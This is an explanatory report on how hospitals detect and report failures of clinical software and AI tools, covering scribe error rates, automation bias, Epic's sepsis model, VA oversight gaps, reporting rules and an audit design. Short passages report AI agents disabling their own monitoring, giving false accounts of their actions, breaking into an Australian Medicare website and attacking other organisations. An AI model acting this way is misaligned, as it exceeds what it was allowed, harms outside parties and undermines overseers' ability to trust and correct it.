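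The VA's leaders have answered critics in general terms. Deputy Secretary Paul Lawrence called people with concerns about the Cleveland go-live "luddites", and Collins said the two latest sites, Cleveland and Anchorage, "had no problems at all". Spokane's users filed about 240 tickets a day, so it is hard to believe that two medical centres changed systems without a single problem. More probably, Collins had not yet heard of any serious ones. The VA could check one known danger by publishing how many orders are in the unknown queue at each of the 13 new sites and how long the oldest has been there.

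## Are AI failures harder for users to notice?

Doctors in Spokane had no reason to complain about lost orders, because the software had confirmed every one. AI tools can fail in much the same way. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same consultations through three commercial AI scribes, and two of the products wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone calls. In one call the doctor said that an examination wasn't possible, but the note still described the patient's rash as an examination finding. The doctor has to catch such errors before signing the note. In Great Britain the regulator doesn't class a scribe as a medical device if it only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review, so safety depends heavily on how carefully clinicians read the notes.

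Staff miss most errors in ordinary care too. In the Australian audits, they noticed only about a quarter of the prescribing errors that could have caused harm. AI errors are harder to notice only if people catch a smaller share of them than that.

### What doctors catch when researchers plant the errors

The closest comparison is a 2025 experiment by Joshua Biro's team, in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, with errors planted in the drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, which is roughly the rate in the Australian audits, or slightly better. But the doctors' task was to review the drafts, while ward staff come across prescribing errors in the middle of other work, so one would hope the doctors would catch a much larger share.

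AI errors can still mislead doctors who have been trained in AI literacy. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour programme in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT running GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One randomly chosen group received suggestions with clinically significant errors, and the other received error-free ones. About 70% of participants in each group used the tool, and the group with the faulty advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes of its own, but that matters little here because the researchers supplied the mistakes. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

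Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

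Those suggestions were only categories on a standard scale, so wrong advice can mislead people even without persuasive prose. Many people suspect that fluent text makes the problem worse, which seems plausible, but the review found no study that had tested this directly.

NYU Langone, a health system in New York, found similar evidence in a working hospital when it tested an AI tool by having it summarise 100 hospital stays. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of those written by physicians, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI summaries. The junior doctors may have edited fewer AI summaries partly because these were better written, but the senior doctors still found errors that the junior doctors might have let through.

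Other studies are more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, an experimental medical AI from Google. The cardiologists reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of its responses, though much of it was mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. That figure excludes any invented content they missed. But cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall, so the benefit of its help outweighed the harm from any mistakes they didn't catch.

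*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that in live trials staff used few of the AI-drafted replies and edited nearly all of the ones they used before sending them. Editing a draft shows that someone read it, but not that they checked its facts.

### How often scribes and summaries go wrong

Published rates of invented content in AI summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for research on such summaries. The 1.47% figure comes from Asgari and colleagues (2025), in whose study 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes. The notes also left out something from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Fox and colleagues point out that some of the study's researchers had ties to a vendor.

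A rate per sentence sounds much lower than a rate per note. If every sentence has an independent 1.47% chance of containing something invented, the chance that a note of 25 sentences contains at least one invention is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{25} \approx 31\%$$

Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would make the true share of notes containing errors lower. But a vendor quoting 1.5% and a critic quoting one note in four could be describing the same product.

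Studies of AI scribes usually count errors by note. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), junior doctors read the doctor's part in 11 scripted visits, and two commercial scribes drafted the notes. The doctors checked the drafts and found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 notes (70%), and 88 of the errors were omissions. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors rated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes in July and August 2024. They reported accidental omissions in 18% of the notes, which is probably too low because they could report only the omissions they noticed.

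Fox and colleagues used AI models as reviewers, which let them examine 565 notes from 142 consultations, none with a real patient. The scribes wrote most of the notes in August 2026 and the rest in June. An AI model searched each note 12 times for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute every important candidate, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived this process in 177 notes (31.3%). The figure is 24.8% without invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record would have less need to guess.

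Several of these errors could harm a patient. One note listed half the dose of paracetamol that the doctor had recommended. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. Aspirin is a standard treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who later read the note might wrongly withhold it.

The headline figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. In a sample of the same notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97% as the standard changed. Two clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they checked, but they also upheld all 13 rejected candidate errors they saw, so they may have tended to agree with whatever the AI flagged. Fox and colleagues have a commercial interest in the subject because they sell evaluation tools, although they published their prompts and all their findings.

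People write faulty notes too. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes in two research collections with the transcripts, every note had at least one material discrepancy. An error rate for AI notes therefore means little without a rate for human notes that the same reviewers counted in the same way. AI notes still scored lower in a comparison at the Veterans Health Administration, where 30 raters scored notes from 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, as HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) reports. The AI notes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

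In a vendor study from August 2026, Fox and colleagues reported that clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes, which is close to the result for drafted replies. Some of the reviewer's flags may have been wrong, though. In a related study, ten clinicians often disagreed about whether a flagged error was real.

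Hospitals still rely on this kind of review to judge whether a scribe is safe. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), which covers a rollout at a single medical group, takes its safety evidence from clinicians who audited and reported on their own notes. The clinicians considered the scribe safe as long as someone checked every note before submitting it. Someone who misses an error when signing a note can easily miss it again when auditing it.

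### Errors that read well, and facts that are missing

Swiss doctors were far less likely to report a confusing screen than a crash, and most of the scribe errors that Fox and colleagues found are even harder to notice than a confusing screen. One patient said the pain had "started yesterday", but the note put its onset at mid-morning on 9 August 2026, and an exact date makes a note look more careful. A few errors are obvious, such as a temperature of 13.7°C or a patient called Gemzar, which is the name of a chemotherapy drug.

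Electronic record systems also failed without showing an error message, but their faults usually followed a rule. Anyone who understood how one order was lost in Spokane could work out where the rest had gone. An AI scribe may list a made-up allergy in one note and record the next patient's allergies correctly, so finding one of its errors is much less help in finding the rest.

Unlike wrong statements, omissions leave nothing on the page for the reader to check. Biro and colleagues suggest that a doctor can recognise a wrong statement on sight but has to remember the consultation to notice a missing one, which gets harder after seeing several more patients. The experiment with drafted replies doesn't quite fit this explanation, because doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. Perhaps this is because they could compare the draft with the patient's message, whereas the consultation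 behind a scribe's note is over by the time anyone reads the note.

Doctors sometimes can't notice an error in an AI scribe's note because they never had the correct information. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two scribes in simulated consultations with an interpreter who made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of these into its notes and the other carried 12. Ten of the 20 were mistakes in interpreting what the patient said, which a doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language can't catch. One scribe carried over eight of those ten, and the other carried over all ten.

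Record systems also omitted information, such as the drugs that vanished from medication lists in Columbus. Fixing that fault required a software change, and better equipment may help reduce omissions by AI scribes. In Menz, Scarfo and colleagues' *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), an AI scribe with a camera recorded simulated medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, and only ten of those errors were omissions.

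### Faults that come and go

Closing a ticket because nobody can reproduce the problem, as Spokane's service desk did, would do more damage with an AI tool, because many models can give different answers to the same input. Suppose an AI scribe omits a drug allergy from 5% of the notes it generates from a particular recording. An analyst who replays the recording ten times still has a 60% chance of seeing no error (0.95<sup>10</sup>), and would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

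None of these studies measured how much scribes vary in this way. The AI checkers that Fox and colleagues tested gave the same verdict on the same note in 93.2% of repeat runs. Record systems also had intermittent faults, such as the electronic signatures in Columbus that failed for no apparent reason. With either kind of software, an analyst needs the original output. For a scribe, that means the unedited draft, and ideally the recording as well.

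Unannounced updates make failures even harder to investigate. Fox and colleagues had no version number for any of the three scribes, and the products update continuously, so the researchers could only record the date of each note. A doctor who complains in August about a note from June may be describing a version that has since been replaced. Upgrades also caused faults in the VA's old record system, but its analysts could usually find out that something had changed.

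Hospitals themselves also change AI tools by rewriting the instructions they give the model. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 health professionals in New York who received AI-drafted replies. After the health system refined its instructions, their use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20%. Hospitals can also use such logs to detect an unannounced update, if staff suddenly start using fewer drafts or editing them more.

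### What happened with Epic's sepsis model

A model can also drift, meaning it gets worse without any update because the patients or the way doctors treat them change. The history of Epic's sepsis model shows how much a model's performance can depend on where a hospital uses it, and how little of that variation its users can see, though this history doesn't measure drift.

In 2018, Epic released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

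The Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers replied that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Later tests elsewhere produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

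Nurses and doctors could notice the false alarms, but hardly anyone at the bedside could tell that the model was missing two patients in three. When it missed a patient, no alert appeared, just as none appears for a healthy patient. Finding the pattern required comparing thousands of stored scores with what later happened to the patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The table shows its performance when each site sets the alert to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

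| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The new version beat the old one at every site, which the researchers could show because they kept the old model running silently. But a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. A hospital's own threshold could also start missing cases if its mix of patients changed.

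The original model also used antibiotic orders to make its predictions, which Wong and colleagues list as one possible reason for its poor results. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected the doctors' own suspicions. If doctors changed their prescribing habits, the same score would mean something different.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled outside tests of five Epic models and found lower and more variable performance than Epic had reported. The Leapfrog tests show that ordinary drug warnings also vary between hospitals, but a rule about a maximum dose doesn't get less accurate because the patients get older. Despite the published evidence, more than 100 organisations still ran the original sepsis model in August 2025, compared with 95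 on the new version.

### Checking AI with AI

AI has a large advantage over a busy ward because a hospital can store and replay everything that went into the system and came out of it. Searching and reviewing 565 scribe notes cost Fox and colleagues about $530 in model fees, or just under a dollar a note, while the record reviewers in Linköping managed 20 patients a month. The log has to come from the surrounding software, because hospitals can't rely on an AI's self-reports alone. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 that AI agents had given false accounts of their own actions.

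Automated checkers are already good at verifying what a note contains. In a 2026 study that Fox and colleagues cite, a checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries of hospital stays.

AI checkers are much worse at finding what a note leaves out than at finding what has been added or altered. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for a single error in one of them, and gave the notes and transcripts to eight versions of a checker. When the error was an addition or alteration, the checkers gave the faulty note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time. When it was an omission, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fox and colleagues attribute this to the model having no text to examine when a fact is missing.

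Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary scoring method | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check within a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

If a clinic produces 1,000 notes a week, about 154 would have omissions at the 15.4% rate Fox and colleagues found in scribe notes. The single prompt would flag 57 of these and miss 97. It would also flag 52 complete notes. A clinician could look through the 109 flagged notes in a few hours, and about half would have a real omission. But the rates in the table come from artificial test notes, and they changed when Fox and colleagues tried the same methods on real scribe output. A hospital would have to measure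 them again on its own notes.

These results may understate what checkers can do, because the ordinary methods used a GPT model with step-by-step reasoning switched off to keep costs down. A Gemini model that was allowed some reasoning flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of the complete ones. More capable models may narrow the gap further. Both improved methods tended to miss omissions when a doctor's note mentioned the same fact twice and the scribe dropped only one mention, perhaps the one in the section where the next doctor will look.

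In the experiment with drafted replies, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, though both rates were low. A human reader can therefore still catch some omissions that a cheap automated checker would miss.

A checker can also miss an error when the material it checks against is wrong. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes tests in which researchers added one invented recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries. The tests used nine leading language models and more than a million prompts, which also covered health myths from social media. The researchers found that models can repeat false claims that appear in realistic hospital notes. If a doctor misses a scribe's invented aspirin allergy and it enters the patient's record, a checker that relies on that record may treat the allergy as correct in every later note.

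## What reporting channels do AI deployers have now?

If a hospital learns that an AI tool has been inventing allergies, it needs to find every note the tool wrote. The VA couldn't do this for the chat tools its clinicians were using. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (11 June 2026) found that nothing in a patient's record identified text written by AI and that the VA's incident reporting system had no category for AI. The VA had these gaps even though it had run an office for safety problems in its record software since 2005 and had more recently gone through the troubled rollout in Spokane.

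### Chat tools in VA clinics

The VA lets its staff use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information, its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician enters clinical information and a prompt, and can copy the result into the patient's record. VA GPT had nearly 100,000 users in September 2025, according to the news site Task & Purpose, and the VA estimated that it saved them two to three hours a week. The VA can't measure how many people use the tools for patient care.

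The inspectors got a partial answer from an app that two employees had built for sharing prompts. They classed 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising and six for other purposes. People who share prompts are probably keener than most users, so the mix may not be typical, but clinicians were clearly using the tools to write notes.

Nobody at the VA centrally checked these prompts or their output. The inspectors were more careful when they used Copilot Chat themselves to review interview transcripts. They used standard, peer-reviewed prompts and then compared the output with the original transcripts.

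At the VA, the chief AI officer's team ran an online forum for comments about the tools, called "VA GPT feedback & discussion", which had 10,997 active users and 1,303 posts and replies in the 90 days to 6 January 2026. But that team had little contact with the VA's National Center for Patient Safety, whose AI lead had managed only one meeting about AI with the VA's digital health office. A clinician who posted about a wrong dose might therefore have got help with the prompt without anyone checking on the patient. The inspectors used the forum's figures to gauge how popular the tools were, and didn't report searching the posts for errors.

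### No mention of AI in the incident reports

The VA's incident reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. The chat tools may have caused no incidents, and the inspectors didn't identify any patient the tools had harmed. But the search could easily have found nothing even if the tools were causing many errors.

Suppose that the chat tools put 1,000 potentially harmful errors a year into patients' records. If staff report 1.3% of them, as they did with prescribing errors in Sydney, that makes 13 reports. If one report in ten mentions AI, the expected number of matches is 1.3, and the chance of finding none is

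$$e^{-1000 \times 0.013 \times 0.1} = e^{-1.3} \approx 27\%$$

The figures of 1,000 errors and one in ten are invented. The real share may be lower than one in ten, because a nurse who reports a wrong dose may not know that a doctor drafted the note with a chat tool.

The center's AI lead told the inspectors that a patient-safety manager might classify an event by what happened to the patient and never record that AI was involved. In 2025 the center had asked for AI to be added to the form's list of causes, but the request led to no formal decision. The VA shares the reporting system with the Defense Health Agency.

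A new category would make AI-related reports easier to find, but it wouldn't help staff notice the errors. The informatics team in western Canada received few reports even though its employer's incident form had included a question about computers since 2016. Labelling AI-written text in the record would probably help more, because it would warn the next reader and let the VA find every affected note after discovering a fault. Clinicians could review the lost orders in Spokane one by one because the software had kept a list of them. The VA has no such list of AI-written notes. Making one would be harder for chat tools than for a scribe connected to the record system, because clinicians copy text from chat tools into the record themselves.

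### The scribe and the search engine

The VA was also piloting an AI scribe, which it treated very differently, classifying it as "high-impact" AI. The White House budget office requires federal agencies to manage the risks of this category, which includes AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect health or safety. The VA therefore had to test the scribe before use, assess its impact, train users and keep monitoring it for poor performance and harm. It also had to provide human oversight, collect feedback and offer people a remedy or appeal.

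According to VA OIG, the scribe's safeguards included a feedback loop and a way to detect patterns of errors. The inspectors didn't report how many errors these had caught, so the scribe is an example of better planning that hasn't yet been shown to improve results.

The VA didn't class the chat tools as high-impact, so they needed none of these safeguards. Its leaders compared the tools to search engines and emphasised the user's responsibility. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool writes new text instead of finding existing pages. The inspectors were right, at least about notes, because a doctor who pastes a visit transcript into VA GPT and asks for a note is using it as a scribe.

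The VA's leaders had some support for their approach, because the budget office had also told agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles to innovation. One leader took this to mean that the VA should "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Putting every prompt through the scribe's full safeguards would be impractical, and clinicians would lose a tool that saves them time. But the VA could have involved its patient-safety center and added a category to the incident form without delaying anyone's work.

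### What the VA has agreed to change

VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short memo published on 15 January before the inspectors had finished their work, warned that the VA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. The VA then gave the patient-safety center a place on the subcommittee that assesses AI. The center planned to add an AI category to the next version of the reporting system and to teach staff to recognise and report AI-related events.

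By May the center had also supplied safety information for the launch of new AI tools. The VA accepted two of the inspectors' three recommendations and agreed with the third "in principle". It aims to complete them all by April 2027, 15 months after the memo. In mid-June, VA OIG's summary page still listed all three as open.

The VA's new guidance will include penalties for inappropriate use of generative AI, and these could discourage reporting. If a doctor pastes an AI summary into a record without reading it and later finds a wrong dose, reporting the error could mean admitting to misconduct. Staff would then have one more reason to correct the record without reporting the error.

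### What American hospitals must do

The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals, including the VA's. In September 2025 it published voluntary guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance has seven parts, including one on monitoring AI tools in use and one on reporting safety events.

Guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommends treating an AI-related error or near miss like any other patient-safety event. Examples include unsafe recommendations and a tool that gets much worse after an update. Staff should record the event in the hospital's existing incident system, and the hospital should share the details, without naming itself, with an independent organisation that can warn others. The two organisations argue that voluntary reporting lets hospitals learn from each other without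 regulation that might slow innovation.

Removing a hospital's name from a report should make the hospital more willing to report, but it also makes the report less useful. Seattle's children's hospital avoided the problems Pittsburgh's had because its leaders could talk to Pittsburgh's leaders. A hospital that reads an anonymous report about the scribe it uses can't ask the other hospital which settings it used or whether the vendor's fix worked.

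The monitoring advice is more practical. Before signing a contract, hospitals should agree with the vendor on who will monitor the tool. They should also arrange to be told about updates so they can recheck it. This would help with scribes that change without notice, if the vendor agrees to announce the changes.

The guidance recommends checking tools more often if they inform or drive clinical decisions, and only "periodically" if they just help with documentation. A hospital could easily put an AI scribe in the second group, even though doctors rely on notes to make decisions and a scribe that invents an aspirin allergy could affect a patient's treatment for years. The VA classes its scribe as high-impact, which is safer.

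American hospitals have one binding but weak obligation that touches on AI. The SAFER Guides are eight federal checklists for the safe use of electronic records, and the 2025 edition also covers AI. According to VA OIG, that edition calls for "real-world testing and monitoring with local data" and for AI experts on oversight committees. CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program Guide* (2026) requires hospitals to declare that they have assessed themselves against all eight guides during the year. A hospital that doesn't meet the programme's requirements loses three-quarters of its annual increase in Medicare payment rates. Medicare pays small rural hospitals in a separate payment scheme 100% of reasonable costs instead of 101% if they don't meet the requirements.

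That is a strong incentive to do the self-assessment, but the hospital declares only that it has done one. A hospital that finds it doesn't monitor its AI tools at all could still truthfully answer "Yes".

### Certificates and published results

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for hospitals that use AI responsibly. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the certificate covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and staff training, and applies to the organisation, not to the AI products it uses. A certified hospital could therefore still use an AI scribe that makes many errors, though it should find out if it monitors the scribe well.

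Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. The announcement opens with a list of key points, which mentions that the network monitors its AI tools for safety and performance but doesn't include an error rate or a number of incidents. (The list carries the label "AI generated", so the network's press office already does what the VA can't yet do with patients' notes.)

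Results from routine monitoring are hard to find. Hospitals have published research on AI tools, such as the comparison of Epic's two sepsis models at four health systems, but these studies usually cover one tool over a fixed period. They don't show how many problems a hospital's staff report in an ordinary month, or how many of those the hospital or vendor fixes. Without these figures, nobody can calculate a capture rate for AI incidents the way Westbrook and colleagues did for prescribing errors.

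### AI tools that count as medical devices

The rules are stricter if an AI tool is a medical device. An American hospital must tell the manufacturer within ten working days if a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and must also report such a death to the Food and Drug Administration. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. Manufacturers must report malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again, but they may never hear of one that a hospital doesn't report. General-purpose chat tools and AI scribes usually don't count as devices, which leaves much of the AI that clinicians now use outside these rules.

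Device reports also have the same weakness as the VA's incident reports. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have played a part in 108 (25%), but 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. The reviewers knew that all the devices used AI, which an analyst searching a general incident system wouldn't know.

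### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further and puts legal duties on deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and software that prioritises emergency patients. Deployers must monitor these systems and keep the logs for at least six months. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider (the company that supplies the system) and then the authorities. The provider generally has 15 days to report the incident after learning of it, or ten if it may have caused a death.

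Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident means death, serious harm to someone's health or other major damage, so most near misses fall outside the definition. The Act mostly leaves reports of injuries involving medical devices to the EU's existing device rules. Keeping logs for six months may also be too little. Newcastle's unsent letters went back about five years by the time anyone in charge noticed them, and a hospital that had deleted its older logs would struggle to find all the patients affected by a similar AI fault.

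The original law set these duties to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A European hospital should confirm which dates are in force before making plans.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

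All these rules assume that only the deployer or its patients are at risk. An AI agent, which can act on other computer systems by itself, can also harm people who have never used it. On 19 June 2026, an agent researching medical spending inside OpenAI broke into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

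OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public at 2:42 am, and nobody there saw it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials heard about the breach nine days after the email.

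The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. He said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI also said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

The delays came at different points from those in Spokane.

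| | Lost orders in Spokane | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 4 days after go-live | Up to 54 days after the breach |
| Whoever can repair it hears | Within a day | At least 29 days later |
| Repair | Cerner removes the unmatched locations after about 11 months | Work is under way 4 days after the email |

In Spokane, staff noticed the fault quickly but had to wait for Cerner to repair it. Services Australia apparently hadn't noticed the intrusion, but it could start repairing its website as soon as it read the email. OpenAI had the logs but took almost two months to find the breach in them and another month to tell anyone in Australia.

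One breach is too little evidence of how quickly AI companies usually warn the people affected, but two other incidents at OpenAI followed a similar course. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't notice until well after the attack had been contained and the FBI alerted, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Earlier in the year, a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Fortune*, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. The wiki case is the closest to Spokane's, because people inside the organisation knew about the problem but their knowledge wasn't enough to bring a prompt response.

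Australia plans to make reporting of AI breaches compulsory, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the country also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", with legislation due in 2027. A legal deadline could have shortened the month between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It would have done less to shorten the first 54 days, because a company can report only the breaches it has found. If the deadline runs from discovery, as it does for providers under the EU's law, a company might have a reason not to search its old logs.

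## How could an AI deployer build an early-warning system?

Suppose a hospital is about to introduce an AI scribe that will draft 2,000 notes a day. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, doctors judged that 5.3% of drafts contained an error that could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. If the hospital's doctors correct nine in ten of those drafts before signing, about 0.5% of signed notes will still contain a serious error, or ten notes a day. (Nine in ten may be generous, given how many planted errors doctors missed in drafted replies.)

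The hospital needs to learn of these errors, especially any that recur, before they hurt many patients. Nobody seems to have published a test of a complete system for doing this. The table lists the parts of one possible design, the finding behind each part, and how much of it is inference.

| Element | Finding behind it | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-written text | The VA couldn't find the notes its chat tools had helped to write | Inferred |
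| Store drafts and model versions | Spokane's service desk closed tickets it couldn't reproduce | Inferred |
| Take baseline measurements | Notes that clinicians write themselves also contain errors | Standard research practice |
| Agree on notice of faults and updates | Cerner's customers had discussed the unknown queue for years | Inferred |
| Set conditions for pausing | Spokane was still losing orders after 20 months | Recommended, untested |
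| Start at a few sites | Seattle's hospital learned from Pittsburgh's | Common practice, benefit unmeasured |
| Have floor staff log hazards | Vanderbilt collected 4,243 shift surveys | Surveys used, hazard question inferred |
| Add a report button | Half of Swiss doctors' incidents reached no official channel | Tested in one intensive care unit |
| Hold daily huddles | One hospital's huddles raised 245 software concerns in a year | Used, never compared with other channels |
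| Check every ticket for danger | Spokane's tickets contained hazards | Inferred |
| Name an owner and reply to reporters | Spokane's users gave up on tickets | Supported by interviews |
| Audit random notes | Sydney's staff reported 1.3% of potentially harmful prescribing errors | Well tested for prescribing, less so for scribes |
| Watch for workarounds | Scanner logs looked normal when nurses scanned doorjambs | Tested for barcode systems |
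| Repeat checks after updates | Hospitals' drug warnings failed in simulated orders | Tested for drug warnings |

### What reports and audits would each find

If staff report 5% of the ten serious errors, the hospital will get one report every two days. Staff may report an even smaller share of an AI scribe's errors. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments that doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, typed into the scribe's app. The 470 doctors used it for 50,123 consultations and commented on 467 (0.93%), of which 390 were potentially about safety. In the Davis pilot, doctors who had agreed to check their drafts found a fault in 32% of them. If San Francisco's drafts were similar, about 16,000 had a fault and doctors commented on only 2–3% of those. This estimate is crude, because the two hospitals may have used different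 products and most of the faults were minor.

The comments also came from few people. At San Francisco, 415 of the 470 doctors left none, and one doctor left 151. Dai and colleagues warn that doctors who don't comment may still have safety concerns, since many people correct an error without reporting it.

In a random audit, clinicians compare a sample of signed notes with what people said in the consultation. If 0.5% of notes contain a serious error, the chance of finding at least one in 600 notes is

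$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{600} \approx 95\%$$

At 20 notes a day, the audit would cover 600 notes in 30 days. The next table compares the average wait for a first report with the average wait for the audit to find an error.

| Type of error | Notes affected per day | Wait for a report | Wait for the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 0.5% of notes, 5% reported | 10 | 2 days | 10 days |
| In 0.05% of notes, 5% reported | 1 | 20 days | 100 days |
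| In 0.5% of notes, nobody notices | 10 | Never | 10 days |
| In 0.05% of notes, nobody notices | 1 | Never | 100 days |

When somebody notices an error, reports reveal it faster than the audit, because any doctor can report it and the audit covers only 1% of notes. But only the audit will find a type of error that users never notice, such as an allergy that the scribe leaves out. Doctors will have signed about 100 notes with that error in the ten days before the audit finds one.

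An audit that finds nothing is easy to misread. Suppose the clinicians check 300 notes and find no serious errors. The true rate could still be as high as the value of $p$ at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1 - p)^{n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 notes, $p$ is about 1%, so finding no serious errors is still compatible with 20 a day at this hospital. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 notes without a serious error.

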